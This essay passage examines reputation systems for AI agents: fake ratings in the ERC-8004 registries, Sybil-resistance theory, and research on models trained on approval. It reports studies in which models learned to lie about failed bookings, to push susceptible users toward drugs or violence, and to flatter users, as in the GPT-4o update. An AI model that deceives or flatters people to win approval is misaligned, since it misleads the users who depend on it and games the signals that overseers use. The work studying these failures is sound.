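An agent that earns a good reputation in one open-source project has to start again in the next, because each project keeps its own record. ERC-8004, a technical standard in use since January 2026, offers AI agents one public record that any buyer can read and almost anyone can add to. No company runs it or decides who may join. The community here is the people and agents who pay other agents for work, such as translating a document or supplying market data, and can rate them afterwards.

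### Three registries

The record is on a blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers store in identical copies. Anyone can add an entry for a small fee, and nobody can secretly change an old one. Users act through wallets, which are like numbered bank accounts, but anyone can open as many as they like without giving a name. Some blockchains can also store and run programs. Ethereum is the best known of these blockchains, and ERC-8004 is a set of programs that runs on it. Copies of the programs also run on other blockchains, including BNB Smart Chain and Base, where fees are lower.

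*ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposed three registries. The identity registry gives each agent a number and a link to a file describing what it does and how to reach it. The feedback registry stores customers' ratings. The validation registry is for independent checks, such as a second party repeating a job and reporting whether the result was right. In mid-May 2026, the validation registry was still only a plan on all three blockchains.

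Suppose a buyer's agent needs a contract translated. It searches the identity registry for translators, opens their files and looks up their ratings. Once validators exist, it might also ask one for a report if the contract is valuable. It then pays, receives the translation and adds its own rating.

The rules on who may rate became looser. In the first draft, both sides had to register, and a seller that accepted a job authorised the buyer to leave feedback. A later draft, Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, no longer required buyers to register but kept the authorisation and limited scores to 0–100. The version in use has neither the authorisation nor the limit, and a wallet can rate any agent it doesn't own or operate. Authorisation would have kept strangers from damaging an agent with false bad ratings, but owners could still have authorised their own second wallets to leave feedback.

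An agent's number is also a token that its owner can transfer. The registry stores ratings under that number, so the new owner gets the ratings too and can put a different agent behind them. The record is therefore a stake, but only a weakly relational one, because its holder can sell it.

### What people registered

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the first study of the registries across several blockchains. It covers every registration and rating on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base from the launch until 13 May 2026, along with the files that the entries link to. The dataset contains 173,473 agents and 155,300 ratings.

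| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Agents with at least one rating | 5% | 5% | 56% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Ratings without evidence of an interaction | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
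| Rated agents with no ratings left after removal | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Overall, only about 7 per cent of the registered agents had a valid file that listed a service, and a listed service may not work. More than half of the agents on Ethereum had no file. Most agents on BNB Smart Chain had one, but tens of thousands of those files contained the same phrase, "AI-driven multi-chain trading agent with on-chain reputation".

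On two of the three chains, ownership was also concentrated. On Ethereum, 1 per cent of wallets owned 58.5 per cent of the agents. Some platforms register agents in bulk for their users, so concentrated ownership isn't necessarily a sign of abuse. One account on Base received 6,975 agents and transferred nearly all of them to separate wallets.

Registrations have since grown a great deal. ASPERN, a company that sells data on blockchain activity, counted 2.36 million across a wider range of blockchains at the end of November on its page *rating changes*. When ASPERN contacted 2,088 of the servers that agents had listed, 279 responded normally. Of the 236,802 rated agents, 92 per cent had only one reviewer.

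### Ratings without customers

Reviewers can attach a file to a rating with proof of payment or a reference to the task, but they don't have to, and the registry doesn't check the file. Almost no ratings had such evidence. Many honest customers may not bother to attach it, so Xiong and colleagues also looked for signs of payment on Base. Agents there can pay through x402, a system for small automatic payments, normally in the digital dollar USDC. Only 6.2 per cent of reviewers had ever sent money in the way that x402 does. The others could have paid by another method, paid from a different wallet, or used a free service, but these explanations are unlikely to account for all of the remaining 94 per cent.

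Proof of payment would help less than it seems to, because an operator can hire its own agent from a second wallet, leave a rating with a valid receipt and get the money back, minus fees. On Base, 669 ratings included a code that leads to a real payment. Xiong and colleagues flagged 92.6 per cent of the ratings with a declared payment as coordinated, the same percentage as for ratings with no evidence.

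Even honest ratings are hard to average, because the registry sets no common scale. Some reviewers give up to 5 points and others up to 100, sometimes under the same label. An agent rated 5 out of 5 by one reviewer and 90 out of 100 by another averages 47.5. On Base, 730 entries were amounts of revenue rather than ratings.

### The shared-funding test

The figures for coordinated reviewers come from tracing who funded their wallets. A new wallet can't do anything until someone sends it some of the blockchain's own currency to pay fees. Xiong and colleagues identified the wallet that first funded each reviewer, then the wallet that first funded that one, and so on. If the trails of several reviewers led back to the same wallet, they flagged all of those reviewers as one group. They also joined groups on different blockchains that shared a funder.

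This can mislabel honest reviewers. Many people buy their first cryptocurrency from an exchange, which may send withdrawals to thousands of unrelated customers from a single wallet. Two strangers who used the same exchange and wrote honest reviews could end up in the same group. So could employees whose company funds their wallets. The further back the test traces funding, the more likely it is to link unrelated wallets. Xiong and colleagues exclude funders that are programs, but describe no exception for exchanges. Running the same test on wallets that never rated an agent would show how often strangers share a funder by chance.

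The test also misses some attackers. On Base, one operator used a program to fund 80 wallets. Each wallet gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the wallets were never active again. This behavior is highly suspicious, but the funding test alone would not flag the wallets because it excludes funding from programs.

The percentages of flagged reviewers are therefore uncertain, but other evidence supports the conclusion that few of the ratings are independent. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 wallets with a common funder wrote 21,863 ratings, about three quarters of all ratings on that blockchain. They rated only 312 agents, and 73 per cent of these ratings were exactly 70, a pattern that 20 unrelated reviewers would be unlikely to produce.

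The groups' motives are less clear. On Ethereum, the flagged ratings raised scores by a median of 11 points among agents that also had other ratings. On BNB Smart Chain, they lowered scores by a median of 9 points, and on Base they made almost no difference. Some groups may have been testing software or running an automatic monitoring service from several wallets. Such a service could be honest and still mislead a buyer who counted its wallets as separate customers.

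### The price of a good score

Suppose an agent has n ratings with a mean of m, and its operator wants to lift the mean to a target τ. If scores can't exceed v_max, the operator adds k top ratings, so that the new mean is

(nm + k·v_max)/(n + k)

This reaches τ when k(v_max − τ) is at least n(τ − m), so the operator needs

k = ⌈n(τ − m)/(v_max − τ)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. An agent with 20 ratings and a mean of 80 needs 20 × 10/10 = 20 ratings of 100 to reach 90. The median fee for a rating on Base was $0.0027, so this would cost about five cents. Xiong and colleagues calculate that the median agent on each blockchain needs only one top rating to reach 90, because most have so few.

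In practice the registry accepts scores far above 100, so the operator in the example could submit a single rating of 290. A competitor can also submit a large negative rating to lower an agent's mean. The most-rated agent in the study had 1,552 ratings and a mean of 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would bring that mean down to zero.

Xiong and colleagues recommend using the median, or a mean that leaves out extreme values, along with limits on scores and on each reviewer's influence. The median does stop a single absurd number from deciding the result, but it is no defence against many fake reviewers. Suppose all 20 honest ratings are 80 and the operator adds ratings of 100:

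| Target score | Top ratings needed with the mean | Top ratings needed with the median |
|---|---|---|
| 85 | 7 | 20 |
| 90 | 20 | 20 |
| 95 | 60 | 21 |

With 20 fake ratings, the two middle values are 80 and 100, so the median is 90. A 21st fake rating raises the median to 100, while the mean is still about 90. Once fake ratings outnumber honest ones, the median is easier to push to the top than the mean. If an agent has only one reviewer, both equal that reviewer's score.

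Xiong and colleagues compare these prices with the money at stake. Among the agents on Base whose x402 payments they could trace, the median agent had received $0.70 in total, about 259 times the cost of a rating. The comparison shows how cheap manipulation is, but it doesn't measure the profit, because the operator would gain only the extra business that a better score brought in. Nobody has yet shown that buyers choose agents by these scores or have lost money by doing so.

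### Filtering by reviewer

Buyers were always meant to filter the registry's ratings by reviewer rather than rely on the raw average. According to the draft on Ethereum's site, unfiltered results are open to fake reviewers. The standard's stated contribution is to make ratings public in a common format, with others expected to build services that decide which reviewers deserve trust. In the version in use, a program requesting an agent's average from the registry must supply a list of reviewers to include. *AgentReputation* (2026), a proposal by Chishti, Oyinloye and Li that Xiong and colleagues cite, likewise stresses the reviewer's credibility and the context of the feedback.

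This is a fair answer to the complaint that anyone can distort the average. But a buyer's agent that is new to the market consults a public record because it has no list of trustworthy reviewers. If it judges reviewers by what other reviewers think of them, an operator can create fake reviewers who praise one another. Xiong and colleagues found that the expected network of services for rating reviewers did not yet exist, although a few companies were calculating their own scores.

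Cairn, a separate system, relies on careful scoring instead of a list of trusted reviewers. Agents use it to rate tools, data sources and other agents on a scale from 0 to 1. Chard, Ellerm and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web*, designed the score so that one rating has little effect. Each starts at 0.5, and a single rating of 0 lowers a newcomer only to 0.458, because the formula mixes the average rating with the starting value until there is more evidence. Ratings also lose half their weight every three days.

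Both features have a drawback. Ten ratings of 0 at once lower a newcomer's score to 0.18, so the limit on a single rating is useful only if ten ratings come from ten different parties. And if nobody uses an agent with a score of 0.18 for nine days, its score rises to 0.44, close to that of a newcomer, so an agent with a bad record can wait instead of creating a new identity.

Chard and colleagues tested the score in simulations with several types of dishonest agent. When a minority of agents gave every other agent the worst rating, hardly any honest agent ended up with a bad score. As the share of these dishonest agents approached half, the system suddenly began giving almost everyone a bad score. Groups that rated their own members well and everyone else badly went undetected once they were no longer a minority. Within the simulated period, the system caught 95 per cent of the agents that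 worked well at first and then started giving wrong answers.

The simulations also showed that avoiding badly rated agents can make them harder to identify. When agents chose partners at random, Cairn identified those that always gave wrong answers almost perfectly, with an F1 score of 1.00. (F1 is a measure of accuracy that falls if the system either misses bad agents or flags good ones.) The score was still 0.94 when agents preferred partners with better ratings, but it fell to 0.07 when they refused to deal with anyone rated below 0.5. Nobody was using the low-rated agents any more, so they received no new ratings to replace the old ones as those faded. Exclusion protects buyers from agents they already know to be bad, but when ratings fade this quickly, someone has to keep checking the excluded agents.

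### Manufacturing a majority

Cairn works as long as most raters are honest, but none of the simulated attackers created extra identities. In a Sybil attack, one party creates enough identities to form a majority. Douceur named the attack in *The Sybil Attack* (2002), and asked how members of a network could tell whether two strangers were two different parties. They could test both strangers at the same time with tasks that each take all the power of an ordinary computer. But someone with ten times that power could pass as ten members, and if the tests aren't simultaneous, one computer can pass any number of them in turn. Existing members could vouch for new ones, but this fails once the attacker controls enough members. Douceur concluded that without a central authority to certify identities, Sybil attacks are always possible except under unrealistic assumptions.

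AI agents make this worse, because one person can easily run many of them for good reasons. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that security researchers could find only about 17,000 human owners behind the more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, or almost 90 agents per known owner.

Cheng and Friedman asked in *Sybilproof Reputation Mechanisms* (2005) whether a cleverer formula could solve the problem. In their model, a reputation function takes all the ratings that members have given one another and calculates a score for each member. The theorem has these conditions:

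- The function is symmetric. It uses only the pattern of ratings, so if members swap names and nothing else changes, the scores swap with them.
- The function is not trivial, meaning that it sometimes gives two members different scores.
- An attacker can create any number of identities and any ratings among them, but can't create ratings from other members.

Cheng and Friedman call a function sybilproof if an attacker can never use extra identities to catch up with a member who ranked higher. They prove that no function that meets the first two conditions is sybilproof.

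To prove this, suppose Bea has a higher score than the attacker. The attacker creates a double of every member, including Bea, and copies every rating. There are now two identical communities with no connection between them. A symmetric function can't distinguish the original from the copy, so Bea's double, which the attacker controls, gets the same score as Bea.

This attack would be affordable on Base, where copying all 122,798 ratings in the study at the median fee would cost about $330, plus the cost of registering the copied agents and opening the wallets. No formula that uses only the pattern of ratings can prevent the attack.

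The theorem doesn't rule out functions that use other information. For example, ratings on a blockchain have dates, and the copies would be newer than the originals. This would expose an attacker in a hurry, but an attacker could also wait for the copies to age. The theorem also doesn't cover systems that verify identities or require deposits that reviewers forfeit for misconduct.

### Starting from someone trusted

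The other way out is to give up symmetry and treat some members differently from the start. Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina did this for file-sharing networks in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (2003). Someone first chooses a few members to trust. Each member then passes its trust on to those it has rated well, in proportion to the ratings, and at each step a fixed share a of all trust returns to the chosen members. Member j's score t_j satisfies

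t_j = (1 − a) × Σ_i c_ij t_i + a·p_j

where c_ij is the share of member i's trust that goes to j, and p_j is j's share of the trust that returns to the chosen members. It is zero for everyone else. A complete copy of the community now gets nothing, because no trust ever flows into it.

Attackers who deceive some honest members gain only a limited amount of trust. Suppose a is 0.2 and honest members pass 1 per cent of all trust to a group of fake members, who pass trust only to one another. The group's total T must satisfy T = 0.8 × (0.01 + T), which gives T = 0.04, so the group holds 4 per cent of all trust however many members it has.

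Dropping symmetry is necessary to make a reputation score sybilproof, but it is not enough. EigenTrust drops it and is still not sybilproof. An attacker that receives this 1 per cent and passes its trust on to honest members has a score of 0.008. If it instead exchanges trust with one fake identity, its score rises to 0.022.

Cheng and Friedman show that measuring trust as a flow can close this loophole. Each positive rating is like a pipe of a certain width, and a member's score is the most that can flow to it from a chosen starting point. An attacker can't raise its own score by adding pipes between fake identities, because everything that flows through them must first come through a pipe from an honest member. But it can still lower a competitor's score. Suppose the starting point has a pipe of width 5 to the attacker and one of width 3 to Bea, and the attacker has one of width 5 to Bea.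 Bea's score is 8 and the attacker's is 5. If the attacker splits into two unconnected identities, one with the incoming pipe and the other with the outgoing one, Bea's score drops to 3, below the attacker's 5. Counting only the best single path prevents the attacker from overtaking anyone this way, since nobody whose best path runs through the attacker can then score higher than the attacker.

*Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea of flow to AI agents' payment histories. Each buyer's ratings start from a network it already trusts, so two buyers can see different ratings for the same seller. The data cover 66 million payments on 16 blockchains. In simulated attacks on 813 buyers, manipulating the ratings cost 20 per cent of everything those buyers had spent. This was about 23 times as hard as manipulating a standard method that recommends what similar buyers have chosen.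 The researchers work for Circle, which issues USDC and has a commercial interest in making payment histories useful.

### Capping the money at risk

Even a rating that is hard to manipulate doesn't indicate how much money a buyer can safely risk. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) instead limits payments through a network of trust links, each with a capacity measured in money. A buyer's agent can pay a seller only if a chain of these links with enough free capacity connects them. The network starts with a few chosen agents, called TrustRoots, that the designers assume to be honest.

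Suppose two honest agents each extend $10 of trust to a dishonest seller, who then creates thousands of fake identities that extend each other $1,000 apiece. Honest buyers still can't have more than $20 at risk at once, because every payment to the fakes has to go through one of the two $10 links. If a buyer pays $8, the system reserves that much capacity along the route. It releases the capacity after good or neutral feedback, but bad feedback permanently removes it, leaving the dishonest group with $12 of capacity.

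This gives dishonest buyers a new way to destroy the trust that connects honest agents. They can pay honest sellers and then complain about good work. Zhang and colleagues limit the damage by capping the length of routes. With at most H links per route, the buyers can destroy at most H − 1 times what they have paid to honest agents. If H = 4, destroying $300 of capacity would cost them at least $100.

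In tests with up to 10,000 fake identities, the money at risk stayed within the limit. Zhang and colleagues had already proved that it would, so the tests mainly confirm that their program works as designed. The tests used Ethereum data and artificial payments, not a live market. Approving a payment typically costs between $0.04 and $0.21 at Ethereum's prices. The payments that Ramji and colleagues studied averaged about $0.09, so for many of them approval would cost as much as the service. Approval makes more sense for larger purchases or on cheaper blockchains.

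AgentValve also loses part of ERC-8004's appeal, because it isn't open to everyone on equal terms. A new seller has to pay a TrustRoot for its first link, like the dues newcomers pay in Friedman and Resnick's model, and whoever chooses the TrustRoots has a lot of power over who can trade. The cap also doesn't prevent a patient betrayal like the xz backdoor, because a seller can gain new capacity through successful sales to honest buyers and later abuse it without any fake identities.

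## Models trained to win an audience's approval

Ratings change an agent when its developer trains the model on them, whereas fake ratings in a registry mislead buyers without changing the agent. In training, the model writes several answers, people or software rate them, and the model becomes more likely to give answers like the best-rated ones. This is the most direct form of the selection route. The community here is the audience, meaning the users, customers or voters whose approval the training rewards.

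### When approval stops measuring service

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) applies Goodhart's law to public rankings of AI models. The law also applies to training on approval. For example, suppose an assistant books flights, and its users see its messages but not whether the airline accepted the booking. 90 of 100 attempts succeed, and users approve whenever the assistant tells them they have a seat. As long as the assistant is honest, its approval rate is 90 per cent, and approval is a good measure of successful bookings.

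Now the developer trains the assistant to raise its approval rate. The assistant can't make the airline's system more reliable, but it can tell every user that their booking succeeded. Approval rises to 100 per cent, and ten travellers go to the airport without a ticket. The rate would still be 100 per cent if every booking failed, so it no longer measures anything the users care about. This can happen even when users are neither vain nor careless, because they can only rate what they see.

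### Finding the users who reward bad advice

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. The model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, already had safety training. They tested four chatbot roles, including booking assistant and therapist. As a booking assistant, the model learned within a few rounds to lie about failed bookings, or to ask whether the user really wanted to travel. As a therapist, it learned to encourage drug use, violence and theft among users who wanted encouragement.

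In these first runs every simulated user rewarded such answers, which is unrealistic for therapy, so Williams and colleagues reduced the share of susceptible users to 2 per cent. The model learned to give those users harmful encouragement and the others sensible advice. This earns more approval than treating everyone alike. If two users in a hundred approve of encouragement and the other 98 approve of honest advice, a model earns 98 approvals by being honest with everyone, two by encouraging everyone, and all 100 if it can tell the users apart and give each group the answer it approves of.

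Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference between this model and the original because they didn't include the cues that triggered the harmful behaviour. The experiment is now mainly of historical interest. It used small models and no real users, although Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also became more harmful under the same training.

### *Moloch's Bargain*

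In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) made models compete for an audience's approval. Each contest compared two messages about the same subject: sales pitches for an electronics product, campaign statements for a candidate, or social-media posts about a news article. The audience was GPT-4o mini playing 20 people with different biographies. Each simulated person wrote some thoughts about both messages and chose one. The competing models had instructions to stay truthful.

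El and Zou used two training methods. Rejection fine-tuning trains the model on the message that most of the audience preferred and the reasoning the model wrote before it. The text-feedback method does the same but also trains the model to predict the audience's written thoughts, which can reveal what people liked about a pitch. They applied both methods to two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and tested each on 1,024 new products, candidates or articles per task. They then used GPT-4o to check the messages for harmful content.

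The table shows the results for text feedback, which won slightly more approval on average. An untrained model would win 50 per cent of contests against itself.

| Task | Model | Contests won after training | Harmful content | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
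| | | | Populism | 26.7% | 29.9% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| | | | Populism | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| | | | Unsafe encouragement | 1.6% | 1.9% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| | | | Unsafe encouragement | 1.0% | 1.4% |

Harmful content increased in nine of the ten comparisons across the two methods. The exception was disinformation in Llama's social-media posts, which fell as the posts became more popular. The paper's abstract gives a stronger impression, partly because it uses relative changes and partly because its figures for sales and elections combine results from different training runs. For example, it sets a 6.3 per cent gain in sales under rejection fine-tuning beside a 14.0 per cent rise in deceptive marketing under text feedback.

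Some of the changes are tiny in absolute terms. Misrepresentation by Qwen rose by 40 per cent, which means about 13 misleading pitches in 1,024 instead of nine. One pitch described a watch case as silicone, which the product description didn't mention.

Outright deception also explains little of the extra approval. Llama's win rate in sales contests rose by 5.9 points, while its share of misleading pitches rose by only 0.3 points. Even if every additional misleading pitch won, and honest pitches in their place would have won half the time, the deception would add less than 0.2 points to the win rate. Most of the gain must have come from better writing, or from exaggeration too mild for GPT-4o to flag. A seller could probably block the flagged pitches and keep nearly all the additional sales.

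The results also depend on how the audience is simulated. When El and Zou described audience members by age, income and similar attributes instead of biographies, the trained models still won more contests. Misrepresentation and populism rose by an average of 18 and 19 per cent, but election disinformation did not change on average and unsafe encouragement fell slightly.

El and Zou tested one result on real people, who chose the trained Llama's product descriptions over the untrained model's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2 per cent). This confirms the gain in approval for one model on one task. But nobody received a product, so no customer could find out that the watch case wasn't silicone and leave a bad review.

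GPT-4o's automated labels are another weak point. People checked 20 examples of each kind of harm and mostly agreed with the labels, but GPT-4o missed four of ten cases of unsafe encouragement. The check covered only ten honest pitches, too few to rule out a low rate of false alarms. If GPT-4o wrongly flagged only 1 per cent of honest pitches, it would flag about ten in 1,024, as many as it flagged for Qwen before training.

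### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The updated model flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, partly because it had been trained to win their approval. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on Sunday 27 April and began to restore the previous version the next day.

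OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's explanation. Sycophancy means a model's excessive agreement and flattery. Training combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and popular with users. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial, together weakened the main signal that had limited flattery.

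Suppose, for example, that a frank answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If user ratings have a quarter of the weight, the frank answer scores higher overall, 0.725 to 0.675. If they have half, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.75 to 0.65. The order switches at a weight of one third, so several small changes can each seem harmless until one crosses that point. OpenAI's account is an early assessment and doesn't separate the effect of user ratings from that of the other changes, which included using more information from users' past chats.

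Before the release, OpenAI tried the update on a small group of users, who seemed to like it. This trial was unlikely to reveal the problem because it relied largely on the kind of approval the training had rewarded. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because of the users' response. It later called this the wrong decision. OpenAI both developed and operated the model, so it could see how users reacted and withdraw it.

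### Flattery in 2026

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports on about 38,000 conversations in which people asked what to do in their own lives. An automatic grader found excessive validation in 9 per cent of them. The rate was 25 per cent in conversations about relationships and 38 per cent in those about spirituality. Excessive validation was also about twice as common when users argued with the model's first answer.

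In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) count agreement as a failure only when the user's claim calls for correction. They tested 14 models with 3,298 messages containing false, disputed or unverifiable claims. Adding a matching profile of the user just before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 7.0 percentage points. This is a general shift towards agreement, whereas the model in Williams and colleagues' experiment used personal information to target susceptible users.

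Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, sent the same 60 opening messages to 102 models from 17 companies and found no upward trend in flattery among newer models. Such a trend would be expected if competition for users rewarded ever more flattery. In their experiment, 1,500 people made economic choices, some after talking to an AI. The ordinary model was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported what the person was inclined to do. When the researchers made the model more flattering, people found it less useful and less enjoyable.

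*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) had found the opposite preference. Participants trusted a flattering model more than one that didn't flatter, rated its answers higher and were more willing to use it again, even though it made them less willing to repair a personal conflict. Both results can be true if people like the amount of flattery they already get but don't want more, as Conlon and Schwardmann suggest. The subject probably matters too, since people have more reason to want support in a quarrel than in an investment decision.

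A flattering adviser can still improve decisions. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people who started with opposite inclinations ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together when they talked to the ordinary model than when they didn't, apparently because it gave them useful information. More flattery weakened this effect.

Some measurements also count courtesy as flattery. In a test described in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026), researchers rewrote people's comments to sound more open to the other person's view, without changing the conclusions. The rewritten comments scored higher on common measures of sycophancy.

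### The best of 27 variants

Developers can also use approval to choose among finished models. On the website Chatbot Arena, a visitor enters a request and votes for the better of two anonymous answers. Software converts the votes into scores, and a model that leads another by 100 points wins about 64 per cent of their direct comparisons. The industry and the press follow the ranking closely.

Singh and colleagues found that developers could test many unnamed variants and publish only the best one's score. They identified 27 variants that Meta tested shortly before it released its Llama 4 models in April 2025. An unnamed variant in effect gives the developer a new identity, because a bad result never becomes part of the developer's public record.

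Publishing only the best score overstates a model's quality, partly because the highest score is likely to be a lucky one. If each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest of 27 scores for identical models will be about 20 points too high on average. In a real test, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059.

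LMArena, the company that ran the ranking, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It points out that the margins of error of the identical copies overlap, and that any developer may test several variants. It also rejects the claim that private testing can add 100 points, which came from a simulation with an arbitrary spread between variants. *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives inconsistent figures for that simulation, about 100 points from 10 variants and elsewhere about 50 from 20. LMArena puts the gain at around 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, which would be a win rate of only about 51.6 per cent, and says it disappears as new votes arrive.

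New votes remove the effect of luck, but not the effect of choosing the variant that voters like best. LMArena considers that choice a benefit because it helps developers find their best models, but this is true only if voters prefer what is useful to them. In Arena votes on replies to mistaken moral claims, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that the more agreeable reply won 23.4 percentage points more often than it lost.

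LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was a version customised for human preference (quoted in Willison, 2025). LMArena then added the version that people could download. The first score was for a different configuration from the one most users would get.

Training on the site's data may have a similar effect. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70 per cent, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test based on Arena requests, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent. The model improved little on other tasks. LMArena replied that an AI judges this test, so the result doesn't show that human voters would like the model more.

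Both sides have an interest in the dispute, since several of Singh's co-authors had entered models in the ranking. Singh and the co-authors recommended publishing every score and limiting each developer to, for example, three private variants at a time. The policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* still allows several variants, with results given only to the developer. Under it, Arena marks a score as preliminary until enough people have voted on the released model, and removes a model that was listed early if the released version differs.

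### Ratings after the outcome

A booking service could ask travellers for a rating after their trip instead of right after the conversation. The ten people stranded at the airport would then disapprove, while ten who had heard the truth in time to book elsewhere might approve, so lying would no longer lead to better ratings.

*RLHS* (2025) describes a way to do this in training without waiting for real outcomes. A simulated user acts on the chatbot's advice, for example by buying a product, and a second model works out whether the product has the features the user wanted. A human or AI rater sees this result before judging the advice. The researchers found that several open models trained this way gave less misleading advice than when trained on immediate ratings. The method's usefulness depends on how well software can predict the outcome, which is much easier when the question is whether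 a watch case is made of silicone than when it is whether someone should leave a job.

A later rating can also be given before the harm appears, for example after a first cigarette but before any damage to the smoker's lungs. In one of Williams and colleagues' settings, simulated users who followed harmful advice had a pleasant first experience and then rated the chatbot more highly, so it learned to push them towards the harmful choice.

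In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the withdrawn update, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and said it would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. The plan was untested, and people can remain satisfied with advice that harmed them.

### Raters whom the model does not flatter

Someone who asks about a quarrel with a partner has trouble noticing when the advice is one-sided. The advice also affects the partner, who never sees the conversation, and the flattering model in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* was less likely to mention the other person. People who imagine themselves in the partner's position might therefore be better raters. None of these studies trained a model on such ratings.

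The closest evidence comes from Bhattacharjee and colleagues, who compared existing ratings from two datasets. When replies responded to mistaken moral claims, Arena voters preferred the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points. Raters in Community Alignment slightly preferred the less agreeable one, by 2.3 points. That dataset was designed to capture diverse values and used paid or recruited raters in five countries. The two datasets also contain different questions and answers, so the raters may not account for the whole difference. Across all claims, the more agreeable reply was preferred by only 8.6 points on Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, and most comparisons were ties.

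Williams and colleagues point out another advantage of separate raters. A model usually has no information about the person who will rate it, so it can't adapt to that person's weaknesses. It can still learn tricks that work on most people. The bridging-based ratings in Community Notes make some of those tricks harder, because pleasing one political camp isn't enough.

Replacing people with an AI judge doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with AI judges whose instructions emphasised values such as empathy and social harmony. It agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than models whose judges were told to play those values down. The researchers had picked values likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen values sometimes increased inappropriate agreement and sometimes reduced it.

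### Checking a sample of conversations

An audit can find problems that ratings miss if it includes the conversations where they occur. If a model manipulates 2 per cent of its users, a random sample of 50 conversations has a 64 per cent chance of including at least one manipulated user, and a sample of 150 has a 95 per cent chance. The auditor also has to recognise the manipulation. In Williams and colleagues' experiment, AI judges were good at spotting a chatbot that encouraged drug use, but often missed subtler steering.

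Williams and colleagues also used such judges during training to remove harmful-looking conversations before the model could learn from them. This often reduced the harm, but in the booking task the model switched to another form of deception, talking users out of travelling instead of lying about failed bookings. Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data was less effective, even when they made up three quarters of it. It improved the model's scores on standard safety tests but did not remove the harmful behaviour.

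Anthropic had a better result when it used an audit. It looked at conversations about relationships in which its models had been too agreeable, identified how users had pressured them, and wrote artificial training examples with the same patterns. In a test that continued real conversations in which earlier models had flattered the user, Claude Opus 4.7 showed half as much sycophancy on relationships as Opus 4.6, and it also improved on other subjects. Many other things had changed between the two models, so Anthropic doesn't claim the new examples caused the improvement. The graders were also Claude models, which may share some of the faults they were meant to detect.

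OpenAI's expert testers had in effect audited GPT-4o before its release, but their doubts were not enough to block it. The company has since promised to block releases over problems of this kind even when user ratings are good. Outsiders would struggle to check whether such audits work, because the harmful behaviour may appear only in conversations like those used in training, and the training conversations are private.

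## The argument that language-model agents cannot hold a reputation

The GPT-4o update changed the model's behaviour but not its name, so for a few days anyone who trusted GPT-4o because of its past conduct was relying on an outdated record. Hu and colleagues argue that this can happen to any agent built on a language model, and that such agents therefore cannot hold a reputation. The community here is everyone, including other agents, who must decide whether to give an unfamiliar agent a task.

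Hu and colleagues set out the conditions under which a reputation works, then describe four features of agents that keep them from meeting those conditions. They warn that reputation scores for agents would be worse than none, because people would delegate important tasks based on scores that mean little. They would rather constrain agents in advance and monitor what they do.

### What a reputation needs

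Hu and colleagues describe reputation as a loop. Others observe a party's conduct, reward or punish it, and keep a record. The record affects who gets the next task, which produces more conduct to observe. They draw eight conditions for this loop from biology, economics and earlier research on software agents:

1. Persistent identity: the party that earned the record is the one that others deal with later.
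2. Behavioural continuity: past conduct predicts future conduct.
3. Iteration: the same parties meet repeatedly.
4. Memory: both the party and the community remember what happened.
5. Observability: others can see the conduct or get reliable reports of it.
6. Sanction sensitivity: the party experiences a bad reputation as a cost.
7. Costly identity: a new name is expensive.
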